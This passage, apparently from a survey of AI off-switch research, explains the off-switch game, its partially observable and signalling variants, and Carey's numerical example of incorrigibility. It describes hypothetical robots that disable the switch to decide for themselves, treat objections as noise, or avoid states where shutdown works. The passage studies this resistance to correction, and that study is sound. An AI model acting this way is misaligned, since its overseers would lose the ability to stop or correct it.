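The slope π′ measures how much more readily the person allows an action as its value rises, and P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. A designer could make the robot more willing to wait by increasing its uncertainty, σ². But in the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and adding more made it less useful.

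*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that normal distributions and this model of human error are usually unrealistic, and works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that if the person's rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will.

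The person's decision is also the robot's only source of information in the original game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), deference therefore depends on both how well calibrated the machine is and what other information it can get.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies robots and people who each see only part of the situation. A robot that sees everything the person sees has no incentive to defer to her. Yet giving the person more information, or the robot less, can make the robot defer less.

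### When the machine has ruled out the truth

The argument fails most seriously if the robot's prior or value function excludes the truth. In the example with +10 and −10, if the robot wrongly gives the bad outcome a probability of zero, it can only interpret the person's attempt to stop the action as a mistake. A missing feature can have the same effect, because an objection based on it looks like noise. Bobu and colleagues' low β would show that the robot doesn't understand the objection, but they suggest ignoring such input as one possible response. That may be sensible for an accidental push, but it would defeat the purpose of an off switch.

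*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example. A robot can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, a programming error turns the minus sign into a plus, and the robot values the risky action at 2 or 54. The robot is still uncertain about θ, but the risky action looks better either way, so no instruction can change its choice. In 5 per cent of cases, the robot has the error and θ is 1, so it takes an action that is actually worth −50. These cases lower the average result by 2.5, which is more than all the other cases can add.

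An off switch doesn't help if the robot can ignore it, because a robot with the error has no reason to obey it. If the designers program the robot to obey the switch regardless of its calculations, the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, and the average result is 0.9. But if the faulty robot can avoid the states in which the switch works, it will, and the average becomes negative again.

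Carey also discusses a check that Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017. The robot follows the person's orders for a fixed number of steps and tests how well its model predicts them. Like the estimate of β, this can reveal some errors in the model, but Carey warns that the robot may still resist correction when the model has an error the check doesn't cover.

He concludes that designers should look for systems that obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified part of the program works. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly treats the command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the robot's task. Its title also calls for non-Archimedean utilities, in which some considerations outweigh any amount of others. A weighted sum with finite weights can't express this, because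 a large enough gain on one feature can always offset a loss on another.
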